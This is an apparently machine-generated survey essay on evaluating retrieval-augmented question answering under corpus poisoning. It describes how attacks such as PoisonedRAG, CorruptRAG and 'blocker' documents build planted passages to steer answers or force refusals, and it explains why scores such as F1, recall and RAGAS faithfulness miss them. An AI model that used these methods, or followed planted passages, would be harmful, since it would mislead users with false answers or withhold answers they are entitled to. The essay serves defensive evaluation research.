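# Measuring the adversarial robustness of retrieval-augmented question answering: where standard metrics fail and what has replaced them

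## How question answering over retrieved documents works, and how it is attacked

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives a question along with passages retrieved from a document collection and generates its answer from both. Researchers at Facebook AI Research introduced it in 2020. A model's training data end at some date and cover many subjects thinly, but with RAG an operator can fill gaps by adding documents to the collection, without retraining the model. Search engines that summarize web pages work this way, as do support assistants and company chatbots that answer from internal files. RAG also gives anyone who can write to the collection some influence over the answers. Measuring that influence is awkward because the usual scores for question answering are designed for collections without deliberately misleading documents.

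### From corpus to answer

The document collection, or corpus, is often very large. Research on RAG attacks often uses three public test collections. Natural Questions (NQ) pairs real search queries with a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from more than one article, and its corpus has 5.2 million passages. MS-MARCO has 8.8 million passages drawn from web pages.

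Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts the documents into passages and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When a question $q$ arrives, the retriever embeds it too and gives every passage $d$ a score

$$s(q,d)=\mathrm{sim}\big(f_Q(q),\,f_D(d)\big),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_D$ are the encoders for questions and passages, and sim is usually a dot product or the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The $k$ passages with the highest scores, the top-k, go forward. Most of the experiments described below set $k$ to five. Some systems add a slower model at this point to re-order the candidates. Software then puts the passages, the question and some instructions into a single prompt, and the language model generates the answer. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented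 Generation*, a survey of 152 papers, find openings for an attacker at every stage of this sequence.

The score $s$ measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether it is true, so a false passage can rank as high as a true one.

The model can also answer some questions without retrieved text, using its parametric knowledge, which sometimes conflicts with the documents. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that models often follow the retrieved text in these conflicts when it is coherent and sounds authoritative. Operators want this behavior because the documents may well be newer than the model. But no fixed policy of trusting the documents suits both an up-to-date page and a forged one, and the two can look the same in the prompt.

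Older reading comprehension tests, of which the Stanford Question Answering Dataset is the best known, give the system one paragraph and a question about it. An attacker has to tamper with that paragraph, and as long as the original sentences stay in, the right answer is still there. In a RAG corpus, a poisoned passage (one that an attacker has added to change an answer) must first rank in the top k among millions of passages. If it does, it may push out the passage that held the right answer. Supporting evidence is often scarce even without an attack. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge the top five passages retrieved for 50 NQ questions with no attack, and for most questions fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer. A RAG system under attack can therefore fail because the correct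 evidence was pushed out or because false evidence outweighed it, and a score on the final answer does not separate the two.

### What the attacker can change, and to what end

In most of these papers, the attacker can add documents to the corpus but cannot edit or delete anyone else's, or tamper with the retriever or the model. Review sites, forums and company wikis all give outsiders or junior insiders about this much access. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

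Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more. The attacker has the retriever's parameters in a white-box setting but not in a black-box setting. This made little difference on NQ with Google's PaLM 2, where the *PoisonedRAG* attack of Zou and colleagues succeeded on 97% of questions in both settings. A more generous assumption, common to these attacks, is that the attacker knows the target question in advance, often word for word. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) defend this assumption in *Machine Against the RAG* by pointing to systems that fill in standard questionnaires or work from a fixed set of phrasings. Their attacker can also query the system repeatedly and revise the planted document after each reply, which the attacker in *PoisonedRAG* cannot do.

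Most papers study an attacker who wants the system to give one particular wrong answer, called the target answer. For example, the attacker may want it to answer "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI. Such attacks could spread false rumors about a company's finances or insert paid product recommendations.

Other attackers only want to stop the system from answering. Shafran and colleagues showed that a single "blocker" document can make a system decline a question, ostensibly because it lacks information or because an answer would be unsafe. A restaurant owner could use this to keep bad reviews out of an automatic summary. The system declines even though the honest passages are still in the prompt and usually in the majority. Models with higher scores on existing safety metrics were more vulnerable, which makes sense because the attack relies on the model's readiness to decline.

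An attacker might also want the system to give any wrong answer, for example to discredit it. This aim has had much less attention, and counting how often the system gives a target answer doesn't show whether an attacker achieved it. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, come nearest to measuring this. They ran 432 configurations of a RAG system under attack and sorted the answers into abstentions (the system declined to answer), correct answers and manipulated ones. Their correct-answer rate falls whatever kind of damage the attack does. But their poisoned passages promoted a specific target answer, so we can learn little from the figures about how far an attacker could get by aiming for any wrong answer.

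### PoisonedRAG and the attacks that followed it

PoisonedRAG, the attack by Zou and colleagues, has become the standard test. For it to work, the retriever must rank the poisoned passage among the top-k for the target question, and the passage must then lead the model to the target answer. Each poisoned passage has one part designed to get it retrieved and another designed to produce that answer. The passages closely match the question's wording, a cue that matters when researchers test detectors on them.

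For the main experiment, the team took 100 questions from each of the three collections, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five passages per question. They counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the output, and compared this rule with their own reading of the answers. Their headline figure, from 2024, is an attack success rate (ASR, the share of attacked questions on which the attack succeeded) of 90%. On NQ, the black-box version reached 88% to 97% across eight models.

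Their baselines show why both conditions matter. When they planted copies of the question itself, the retriever returned them almost every time, but the model gave the target answer on only 3% of NQ questions. When they planted the false claim without the text meant to get it retrieved, about half of the passages reached the top five, and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, though, the false claim alone succeeded on every question, because its wording was already close enough to the question to be retrieved.

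In this set-up, the attacker added five poisoned passages and the retriever returned five passages, so nearly everything the model received was poisoned. When Zou and colleagues raised $k$ above five, clean passages returned to the prompt and the success rate fell. The headline figure therefore describes a model with almost no clean evidence, which is a very different situation from one where the model must weigh false passages against true ones.

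Later attacks tried to succeed with a single passage, which is harder. When Zhang and colleagues limited PoisonedRAG to one passage, the success rate of its black-box version fell to 52–69% on NQ. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, presents the correct answer as out of date and succeeded on 85–97% of the same questions with one passage. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduced AuthChain, a one-document attack that relies on invented authorities and also works on questions that need several facts. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) places the false answer in a story about how knowledge of the subject has changed. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five one-passage attacks, including their own, on eight models.

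| Study | Poisoned passages per question | Models attacked | PoisonedRAG on NQ (black-box) | Best attack for each model on NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | eight, from Vicuna-7B to GPT-4 | 88–97% | 94–99% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | four, GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | 52–69% | 89–97% |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | 1 | eight, Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 | 33–68% | 55–92% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | four, with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 30–46% | 86–91% |

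The rows are not fully comparable. CorruptRAG's AK variant, in which a language model rewrites the passage, succeeded against GPT-4o on 85% of NQ questions when Zhang and colleagues ran it and on 44% when Zhurekbay and colleagues did. Both teams used the same retriever, one poisoned passage and the top five retrieved passages. But Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, which probably selects questions on which the unpoisoned evidence or the model's own knowledge is strong. Prompts, target answers and versions of GPT-4o may also have differed. Lu and colleagues searched only 115 to 127 unpoisoned passages for NQ instead of 2.7 million, and they state that their results do not measure retrieval over the full collections.

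Some attacks work better on newer models than on older ones. CorruptRAG-AK succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 69–91% of cases across the three collections, well above its rates against the older GPT-4o in the same experiments. A single PoisonedRAG passage succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 30–46% of cases. Parametric knowledge may explain part of the gap between the two attacks. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested passages that explain away the correct answer and assert the target answer. When they removed the explanation and left only the assertion, success fell by an average of 17 percentage points across four models. Apparently, a model that already knows the right answer is easier to mislead if the passage addresses that answer. Because success rates differ this much between attacks, a rate for "poisoning" is hard to interpret unless the attack is named.

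### Noise, honest error and poisoning

Papers use the word "adversarial" for several kinds of bad text, and results on one kind do not carry over to another.

Random noise is irrelevant or garbled text that supports no particular answer. One baseline in *PoisonedRAG* used character strings that an algorithm had tuned for retrieval. The retriever returned them nearly every time, but the model gave the target answer on only 1–3% of questions. Although this method is called corpus poisoning and its passages are deliberate, they act as noise once they reach the prompt. The low figure does not show that the model answered the other questions correctly. All five retrieved passages were garbled, so it had no evidence, and the figure leaves out any other wrong answers.

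Some documents mislead by accident, such as an old article that names a minister who has since resigned, or a page about another person with the same name. They support a wrong answer, but nobody wrote them to fool this system on this question. Their errors are scattered, and the corpus will often contain a correction. Accuracy on such documents is a fair guide to how well the system performs in ordinary use.

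An average over natural errors does not bound what an attacker can do through deliberate poisoning, because the attacker chooses text that causes failure and can choose new text after a defense appears. Confusingly, Mu and colleagues reserve "adversarial attacks" for small perturbations that disturb the retriever's ranking, and classify planted falsehoods as "data poisoning".

Prompt injection also differs from poisoning in the *PoisonedRAG* style, because the planted passage contains an instruction to the model rather than only false evidence. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a detector built on a language model flagged 95% of injected instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG passages, so a defense that works very well against injected instructions can be nearly useless against false evidence.

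### What a robustness metric should tell its reader

Suppose an attack cuts two systems from 80 correct answers in 100 to 50. One system now gives the attacker's answer 30 times, and the other declines to answer 30 times. Both systems have the same accuracy, but their attack success rates are 30% and zero, so the attack success rate misses the second system's lost answers. A useful metric, or more likely a small set of them, has to show how much the attack changed a system's behavior, in which direction, and how visible the change is to the user.

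To attribute a wrong answer to the attack, evaluators must compare it with the system's answer to the same question before the attack. In Zou and colleagues' main tests, the system answered only 70% of NQ questions correctly with a clean corpus, so a wrong answer after poisoning is not by itself evidence that the poison worked. Lu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the system did not already give the target answer with the clean corpus. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, record results for each question with and without the attack, and with and without a defense. They also distinguish endorsing the target answer (giving it as true) from merely mentioning it.

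Whether an attacked system gives the planted answer or abstains depends heavily on the model. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) compares six models under five families of attack. Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma frequently gave answers that matched the planted text on NQ, while GPT-5-mini mostly abstained. Pereira and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b abstained 8 percentage points less often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout and gave manipulated answers 17 points more often. But results for the same model can vary between studies. Zhurekbay and colleagues found the target answer in 50–84% of GPT-5-mini's outputs on NQ, which is hard to reconcile with a model that mostly abstains. They counted any output that contained the target answer, even if it named the answer only to reject it. That rule may explain some of the difference, and different prompts may explain more.

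A single attack success rate is also easiest to game, even by accident, when a system can refuse to answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that a refusal normally counts as a failed attack, so a defense can report a rate near zero by refusing most questions. None of the papers it reviews gives the share of refusals, though Pereira and colleagues do. It also cites work on severity, which the success rate doesn't measure, so two systems with equal rates can do very different amounts of harm.

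Shafran and colleagues argue that a refusal is a stealthier outcome than a wrong answer, because models often decline and nobody can fact-check a refusal. The attack does stay hidden, but the user at least knows that they have no answer and can look elsewhere. A user who gets a fluent wrong answer may have no reason to look. For that user, it matters a great deal whether the system presents the planted answer as confidently as a true one, which a count of successful attacks does not measure.

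## What the standard scores can and cannot register

Each of the usual scores is computed from a few inputs, such as the system's answer and a reference answer, or the answer and the retrieved passages. An attack can change a score only by changing one of those inputs. One example is enough to compare the scores. The question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the reference answer is "Canberra", and an attacker has planted passages to make the system answer "Sydney".

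### Comparing the answer with a string

The usual forms of exact match (EM) and F1 come from *SQuAD* (2016), the paper that introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. The scorer first removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" from the answer and the reference. The commonly used scoring script also converts both to lower case. EM is 1 if the resulting strings are identical and 0 otherwise.

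F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the normalized answer has $n$ words, the reference has $m$, and they have $c$ words in common. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$P=\frac{c}{n},\qquad R=\frac{c}{m},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2c}{n+m}.$$

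If a question has several reference answers, the scorer keeps the best match. It then averages over all questions.

Even careful people lose points under these rules. The SQuAD team took one crowd worker's answer to each question as a prediction and scored it against the other workers' answers. People scored 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1 on the test set, losing points mostly because they disagreed about inessential words. For example, one worker answered "monsoon trough" and another answered "movement of the monsoon trough", which gives EM 0 and F1 0.67. Human testers for *Quasar* (2017), a later pair of question-answering datasets, lost credit for typing "0" when the reference was "zero".

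SQuAD's answers were short extracts from a paragraph, whereas a language model often replies in a sentence. Zou and colleagues rejected EM for this reason, since it treats "Sam Altman" and "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" as different answers. They searched each output for the target answer instead. If $a_i$ is the output for question $i$ and $t_i$ is the target answer, the substring version of the attack success rate over $N$ questions is

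$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,t_i \text{ is a substring of } a_i\,\big].$$

Researchers often measure accuracy the same way, by searching for the reference answer. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) uses both searches, after minor normalization, as its main measures of a defense.

The table scores five possible answers to the example question.

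| Answer | A reader's verdict | EM | F1 | Contains "Canberra" (accuracy) | Contains "Sydney" (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | correct | 1 | 1.00 | yes | no |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | correct | 0 | 0.33 | yes | no |
| It is Sydney, not Canberra | hijacked | 0 | 0.33 | yes | yes |
| Some passages say Sydney, but the capital is Canberra | correct | 0 | 0.22 | yes | yes |
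| I don't know | abstained | 0 | 0.00 | no | no |

For these five answers, EM is 20%, mean F1 is 0.38, substring accuracy is 80% and ASR is 40%. A reader would count three correct answers, one success for the attacker and one abstention. None of the four scores matches that count. Substring accuracy and ASR add up to 120% because two of the answers contain both city names.

The second and third answers get the same EM and the same F1, although one is right and the other repeats the attacker's claim. F1 treats each text as a bag of words, so it ignores word order and counts "not" as just another unmatched word. When the reference is a single word and the answer contains it once, $F_1 = 2/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of words in the answer. A correct 19-word answer therefore scores 0.10. A defense that makes the model explain why it rejected a passage would lower F1 even if every answer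 stayed correct.

The bare answer "Sydney" gets EM 0 and F1 0, the same as "I don't know". Adding "not Canberra" raises the hijacked answer's F1 to 0.33, higher than that of the careful correct answer in the fourth row. Substring ASR also counts that careful answer as a successful attack, although a user who reads it learns both the right answer and that some sources are wrong. Dahal and Xiong distinguish endorsing a claim from mentioning it to handle such cases.

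Searching for a string can also fail in less obvious ways. If the target answer is "no", a literal search finds it inside "I don't know". If the target is "12" and the system writes "twelve", the search misses a real success. Only a comparison with human readers can show how often such errors occur in real outputs. The errors don't necessarily change how two systems rank. The sparse-attention paper repeated its evaluation with an LLM judge, and its defense still beat the system it was compared with, usually by a wider margin.

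The "F1-Score" that Zou and colleagues report measures how well the planted passages are retrieved, not the quality of the answers. It combines the share of the top-k passages that are planted with the share of the planted passages that reach the top k, so a high value is good for the attacker. Because they planted five passages and retrieved five, the two shares are equal, and F1 is the fraction of the prompt's passages that the attacker wrote.

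### Scoring the retrieved passages

Recall@k measures whether the retriever found the evidence. Let $\mathcal{R}_q$ be the passages that annotators marked as relevant to question $q$, and let $\mathcal{T}_k(q)$ be the top k:

$$\mathrm{Recall@}k=\frac{|\mathcal{R}_q\cap\mathcal{T}_k(q)|}{|\mathcal{R}_q|}.$$

Recall@k counts only the relevant passages in the top k, regardless of what else is there. Suppose the corpus has one relevant passage about Canberra, and it ranks fifth behind four planted passages about Sydney. Recall@5 is 1.0, just as it would be with a clean corpus. Recall falls only when planted passages push the relevant one out of the top k, which can easily happen in a set-up like the main PoisonedRAG experiment. A single planted passage can push out only the last-ranked passage, so recall barely changes under the one-passage attacks that now matter most.

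In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents for each of 300 queries to SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific documents. Each planted document repeated the query and added text from a prompt-injection benchmark. With BM25, a standard keyword-matching retriever, the share of queries with at least one of their planted documents in the top ten rose from zero to 100%, while Recall@10 fell only from 0.781 to 0.718. Someone who looked only at recall might have thought the retriever was just slightly worse.

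The effect is clearer with one planted document per query. Sung and colleagues used a retriever that combines keyword and semantic ranking, and the planted document again appeared in the top ten for every query. Yet the share of queries with some relevant evidence in the top ten fell only from 66.3% to 64.7%.

nDCG does better because it takes rank into account. A relevant document at rank $r$ earns credit of $1/\log_2(r+1)$, and the total is divided by the best total possible. If five planted documents push a relevant one from first place to sixth, it keeps all its credit under recall@10 but only 36% under nDCG@10. In the BM25 test with five planted documents, nDCG@10 fell from 0.662 to 0.255. But nDCG shows only that something has displaced the evidence, not what displaced it. When Sung and colleagues repeated the test with planted documents that contained only the query, without an attacker's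 instructions, BM25's nDCG on SciFact was identical.

To fill this gap, they report *exposure*, which is 1 for a query if any of its planted documents reaches the top ten. They also define *safe retrieval*, written here with $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of all planted documents:

$$S_q=\mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{T}_{10}(q)\cap\mathcal{R}_q\neq\varnothing\ \text{ and }\ \mathcal{T}_{10}(q)\cap\mathcal{A}=\varnothing\,\big].$$

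With BM25 on SciFact, safe retrieval fell from 80% of queries to zero, although 74% still had relevant evidence in the top ten. Safe retrieval is a strict measure, and Sung and colleagues warn against reading it as the probability of a wrong answer, since they never ran a language model on the results. Pereira and colleagues add two finer measures, the rank of the poisoned passage and the difference in similarity score between the best poisoned passage and the best clean one. Computing any of these requires knowing which documents were planted, so a researcher who planted them can do it but the operator of a live system can't.

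*Context precision* is a newer ranking score that relies on a language model instead of annotators. It comes from the RAGAS software, and *ragR* (2026), which implements RAGAS-style evaluation in the R programming language, uses it as one of four core metrics. A judge model looks at each retrieved passage and decides whether it was useful for arriving at the reference answer ($v_i=1$) or not ($v_i=0$). If $P_i$ is the share of useful passages among the first $i$, then

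$$\text{Context precision@}k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}P_i\,v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_i}.$$

If the Canberra passage ranks first, with four planted Sydney passages below it, and the judge finds only the Canberra passage useful, context precision is 1.0, because passages below the last useful one don't lower the score. With one planted passage above the Canberra passage, the score is 0.5, and with four above it, 0.2. The score therefore falls when poisoned passages outrank the evidence, but it falls by the same amount when merely irrelevant passages take those places.

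RAGAS also offers a variant for users who have no reference answers, in which the judge compares each passage with the system's own answer. If the system has answered "Sydney", the judge counts the Sydney passages as useful. Four Sydney passages followed by the Canberra passage then give a context precision of 1.0, compared with 0.2 when the judge has the reference answer.

### Faithfulness and the other judged scores

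Evaluators of a deployed system rarely have reference answers. RAGAS (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) and ARES (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) offer scores that don't need them. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) identifies these two as the notable automated frameworks for RAG evaluation.

RAGAS computes faithfulness in two steps. A language model first breaks the answer into short statements. It then looks at the retrieved passages and decides, yes or no, whether they support each statement. If $S$ is the set of statements and $V$ is the subset that the passages support, then

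$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{|V|}{|S|}.$$

*A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) still uses the same two steps, neither of which compares the answer with anything outside the retrieved passages. If a planted passage states that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the system repeats the claim, the answer contains one statement, the passage supports it, and faithfulness is $1/1=1.0$. The table gives the score that a judge would assign if it made no mistakes.

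| Retrieved passages | "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest only | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Poisoned only | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Some of each | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the prompt contains only poisoned passages, the score counts a correct answer from the model's parametric knowledge as made up. The last row assumes that one supporting passage is enough, which is the natural reading when a tool checks each statement against one document at a time, as *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) does in its version of RAGAS. A judge that reads all the passages together might notice the contradiction, but the RAGAS instructions only tell it to check whether the context supports the statement, not what to do when the context also supports the opposite.

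Even the answer "It is Sydney, not Canberra" can score 1.0, because a CorruptRAG passage would support both the claim that the capital is Sydney and the claim that it is no longer Canberra. "I don't know" makes no claim about Australia. If the judge extracts no statements from it, the formula divides by zero and the software has to apply some convention.

*Answer relevance* measures whether the answer addresses the question. A language model reads the answer and writes $n$ questions $q_1,\dots,q_n$ that it could be answering. The score is the average similarity between these and the original question $q$, using the cosine between their embeddings:

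$$\text{Answer relevance}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{sim}(q,q_i).$$

Answer relevance depends on how well a model can recover the question from the answer. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" both suggest the question "What is the capital of Australia?", so both should score close to 1. Es and colleagues state that the score does not take factuality into account. "I don't know" gives the model almost nothing to work from, so it should score low. Answer relevance can therefore distinguish an abstention from a hijacked answer, which EM and F1 cannot do, but it scores the hijacked answer higher.

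The 2023 paper uses *context relevance* instead of context precision as its third score. This is the fraction of retrieved sentences that a language model considers helpful for answering the question. Poisoning could easily raise it. A black-box PoisonedRAG passage is the question followed by about 30 words built around the target answer, so nearly every sentence is on topic. A genuine encyclopedia passage about Canberra would probably include several sentences on the city's history and population, each of which would lower the score.

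ARES asks similar questions but trains its judges for them. A language model first writes questions and answers from passages in the corpus. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then use these to train three smaller classifiers, which decide whether a passage is relevant to the question, whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and whether the answer is relevant. Each score starts from the share of cases that the classifier accepts. About 150 or more human-labeled examples serve to correct the classifier's errors and to put a confidence interval around the result. In its simplest form, this correction (called prediction-powered inference) estimates the true rate as

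$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j-f(x_j)\big),$$

where $f$ is the classifier's verdict, the first sum covers the $N$ unlabeled cases, and the second covers the $n$ cases for which there is a human label $y_j$.

The correction doesn't help with poisoned passages. The human annotators, like the classifier, judge whether the passage supports the answer, and an honest annotator would say that a passage stating that Sydney is the capital supports "Sydney". Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained the relevance classifier to reject passages on other subjects or other passages from the same document, and the faithfulness classifier to reject answers from elsewhere or answers that contradict the passage. None of these examples is a passage that is on the subject but false, so the classifiers had no examples from which to learn to reject one.

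Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Trustworthy RAG* that a system that answers faithfully from a poisoned document scores well on RAGAS and ARES while misleading its user. They didn't run either tool on poisoned text, so they base this claim on how the metrics are defined. I would be surprised if a test contradicted it, because the argument assumes only that the judge follows its instructions.

 

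The closest Giri and colleagues come to measuring this is a test of one component of their own system, an entailment check in which a smaller model estimates whether each retrieved document implies the answer. They ran it on 100 samples from TruthfulQA, about 15 of which had a poisoned source document. On its own, the check flagged none of the poisoned samples. This fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because the test was very small and a sample counted as poisoned even if the altered document never reached the prompt. They also didn't record whether the language model had adopted the false claim, so some of the unflagged answers may have been true.

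Some tests are designed to reward behavior that an attacker wants. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests for language models, includes a benchmark called FaithEval with 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts. In one of its three tasks, the context contains a counterfactual premise and the model earns credit by following it strictly, which is what an attacker hopes for. In another, the documents contradict each other and the model earns credit by reporting the conflict, which would help a user whose corpus contains both honest and poisoned passages. The final score is a single percentage across all the prompts, so it does not separate the two behaviors.

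### What these scores were built to find

The scores can still serve their original purpose. Es and colleagues describe theirs as proxies for correctness where reference answers may not be available. The proxy works because an answer is true if the passages are true and every claim in the answer follows from them. Faithfulness measures whether the claims follow from the passages, and the operator has to vouch for the passages themselves. This is a sensible arrangement for a company that answers questions from its own reviewed manuals. Under poisoning, the claims still follow from the passages, but the passages are no longer all true.

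Faithfulness scores work well when nobody has tampered with the retrieved passages. Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events and had ChatGPT answer a question about each, once with the page's introduction and once without. Their faithfulness score agreed with human annotators on which answer was more faithful in 95% of cases, compared with 72% when they asked ChatGPT to rate faithfulness from 0 to 10. Their scores for answer relevance and context relevance agreed with annotators less often, in 78% and 70% of cases. On a separate dataset of human judgments about attribution, Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimated the rate of unsupported answers to within 2.5 percentage points.

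Faithfulness scores also catch errors that comparison with a reference misses. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, found that unconstrained frontier models generally did better on ROUGE and BERTScore, which measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text. Grounding checks showed that the advantage came from parametric knowledge instead of the retrieved papers, which is a fault for a scientist who wants to follow a citation. But when the corpus is poisoned, relying on parametric knowledge might keep the answer correct, so an operator who tunes a system for faithfulness alone could make it easier to poison.

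Recall@k is useful for a similar reason. It directly measures whether the retriever is finding the right passages, and if they never reach the prompt, the operator needs to repair the retriever. Support checks can even help after an attack. Once someone knows that an answer is false, the passages that support it are the obvious ones to suspect, and *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) compares a support check of this kind with other methods for tracing poisoned passages.

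### Limits of the formula and limits of the test set

A better test set would eliminate some of these failures. Others are built into the formula, which receives identical inputs for two different outcomes and so gives them the same score, whatever questions or documents the test uses.

Accuracy on a clean corpus gives no information about attacks, but it can drop sharply once the corpus is poisoned. *VerTox* (2026) tested two language models on 100 questions and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. With the original passages, accuracy reached 0.70 for both models. With adversarial documents among the passages, it stayed near 0.30 whether the models received one passage or ten. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the attacker's successes from abstentions and other mistakes. The scorer also needs the attacker's target answer and a way to recognize refusals.

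Adding reference answers, such as both "0" and "zero" or common full-sentence forms, is easy and would fix some of the faults of EM and F1. But whatever references are listed, F1 will still give credit to "It is Sydney, not Canberra" because it contains the word "Canberra". Similarly, an evaluator can avoid target answers such as "no" that appear inside other words, but any output that names the target to reject it will still count toward substring ASR.

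ASR also depends on the test collection. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) expanded the usual collections with more relevant text, kept the same ASR formula, and found that success rates consistently dropped. The high rates on the original collections therefore partly reflect how little unpoisoned evidence they contain for each question.

Faithfulness is the clearest example of a metric limited by its formula, which scores an answer by whether the retrieved passages support it. Adding poisoned questions to the test set doesn't expose the problem and may hide it, because every answer that copies a planted passage raises the average. The judge would have to check claims against a trusted source instead. Some factuality metrics do this, but an operator with a trusted source covering every question could have used it as the corpus.

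In an experiment with reference answers, faithfulness is more useful when the evaluator compares it with correctness for each question. A wrong but faithful answer repeats something false in the passages, which points to poisoning or an unintentional error in the corpus. If the answer is wrong and unfaithful, the error more likely comes from the model itself. A right answer that no passage supports probably comes from the model's parametric knowledge, and under attack it may mean the model resisted the poisoned passages. Separate averages of the two scores don't show which answers were both faithful and wrong. Neither score depends on the system's confidence, so a hesitant "Sydney" and a certain one count the same.

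## How well automatic scoring of attacked answers agrees with human readers

String matching, which looks for the reference answer's wording, often misjudged free-form answers even before researchers used it to count successful attacks. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo and colleagues (2023) read models' answers to a sample of NQ questions and compared their own judgments with the results of string matching. Matching underestimated every model they tested. In more than half of its failures, the answer differed from the reference only in wording.

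Looser matching can instead accept wrong answers. Dynabench, a platform where people write questions to defeat a model, accepted any answer with an F1 of at least 40%, and a 2022 report found that wrong answers passed this cutoff. If the reference answer is "Canberra", then "Sydney, not Canberra" passes with an F1 of 50%, while "Canberra is the capital of Australia" fails with 33%.

In a poisoning attack, the evaluator knows in advance which wrong answer to look for, which makes successful attacks easier to count. But the right and wrong answers often appear in the same reply, because attacks such as CorruptRAG mention the right answer in order to dismiss it, and because a model that detects the conflict may report both.

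### Substring matching compared with human readers

Zou and colleagues checked their substring rule by reading five models' outputs on NQ under both the black-box and white-box attacks. The substring ASR averaged 95.8% over the ten model-attack combinations and the human ASR averaged 93.0%, and they concluded that the rule is reliable. The substring ASR was higher in eight of the ten combinations, by up to 8 percentage points, and slightly lower in the other two, both with PaLM 2.

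The substring rule can score failed attacks as successes even when its average is close to the readers' average. In the white-box attack on GPT-4, the readers counted 93 successes in 100, which leaves seven failures. The rule counted only one failure, so it scored at least six of those seven as successes. This weakness barely changes the total when nearly every attack succeeds, but it could matter a great deal in a test of a good defense, where most attacks should fail.

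Substring matching can count a failed attack as a success. In one example, the question asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, and the attack's target answer was John Williams. The language model that wrote the poisoned passage had placed the false claim "in an alternate universe". GPT-4 repeated that qualification, then added that in our reality the composer was Andrew Lloyd Webber. The substring rule counts this as a success because the output contains "John Williams", but a human reader would see a correct answer. The opposite error occurred when the target was "2" and GPT-4 replied that *From Dusk till Dawn* has "two seasons", which matches the target in meaning but doesn't contain the digit.

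Replies that name both the correct answer and the false one were probably rarer in this experiment than they would be elsewhere. Nearly all the retrieved passages were poisoned, so the model had little evidence against the false claim, and the prompt called for a short answer, which left little room to discuss it. I expect more of these replies when only one of several passages is poisoned, and this check provides little evidence of how well the rule scores them.

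Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to avoid the accidental matches that substring matching produces, such as "no" inside "I do not know". They compared both methods with their own reading of the answers to MS-MARCO questions.

| Attack | Substring ASR | Judge ASR | Human ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 58% | 69% | 73% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 49% | 59% | 58% |
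| Prompt injection | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| Corpus poisoning (noise) | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 93% | 96% | 96% |

The "no" example would make the substring rate too high, but the rate is too low in five of the six rows. The types of question may explain this. MS-MARCO includes questions such as what happens in a wrist sprain or how much a lipid panel costs, whose answers a model can easily reword. NQ answers are more often names and dates, which leave less room for paraphrase.

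The error also distorts the comparison between attacks. CorruptRAG-AK beats black-box PoisonedRAG by 35 points when answers are scored by substring matching, but by 23 when humans read them, because substring matching understates PoisonedRAG's success rate by 15 points and CorruptRAG-AK's by only 3.

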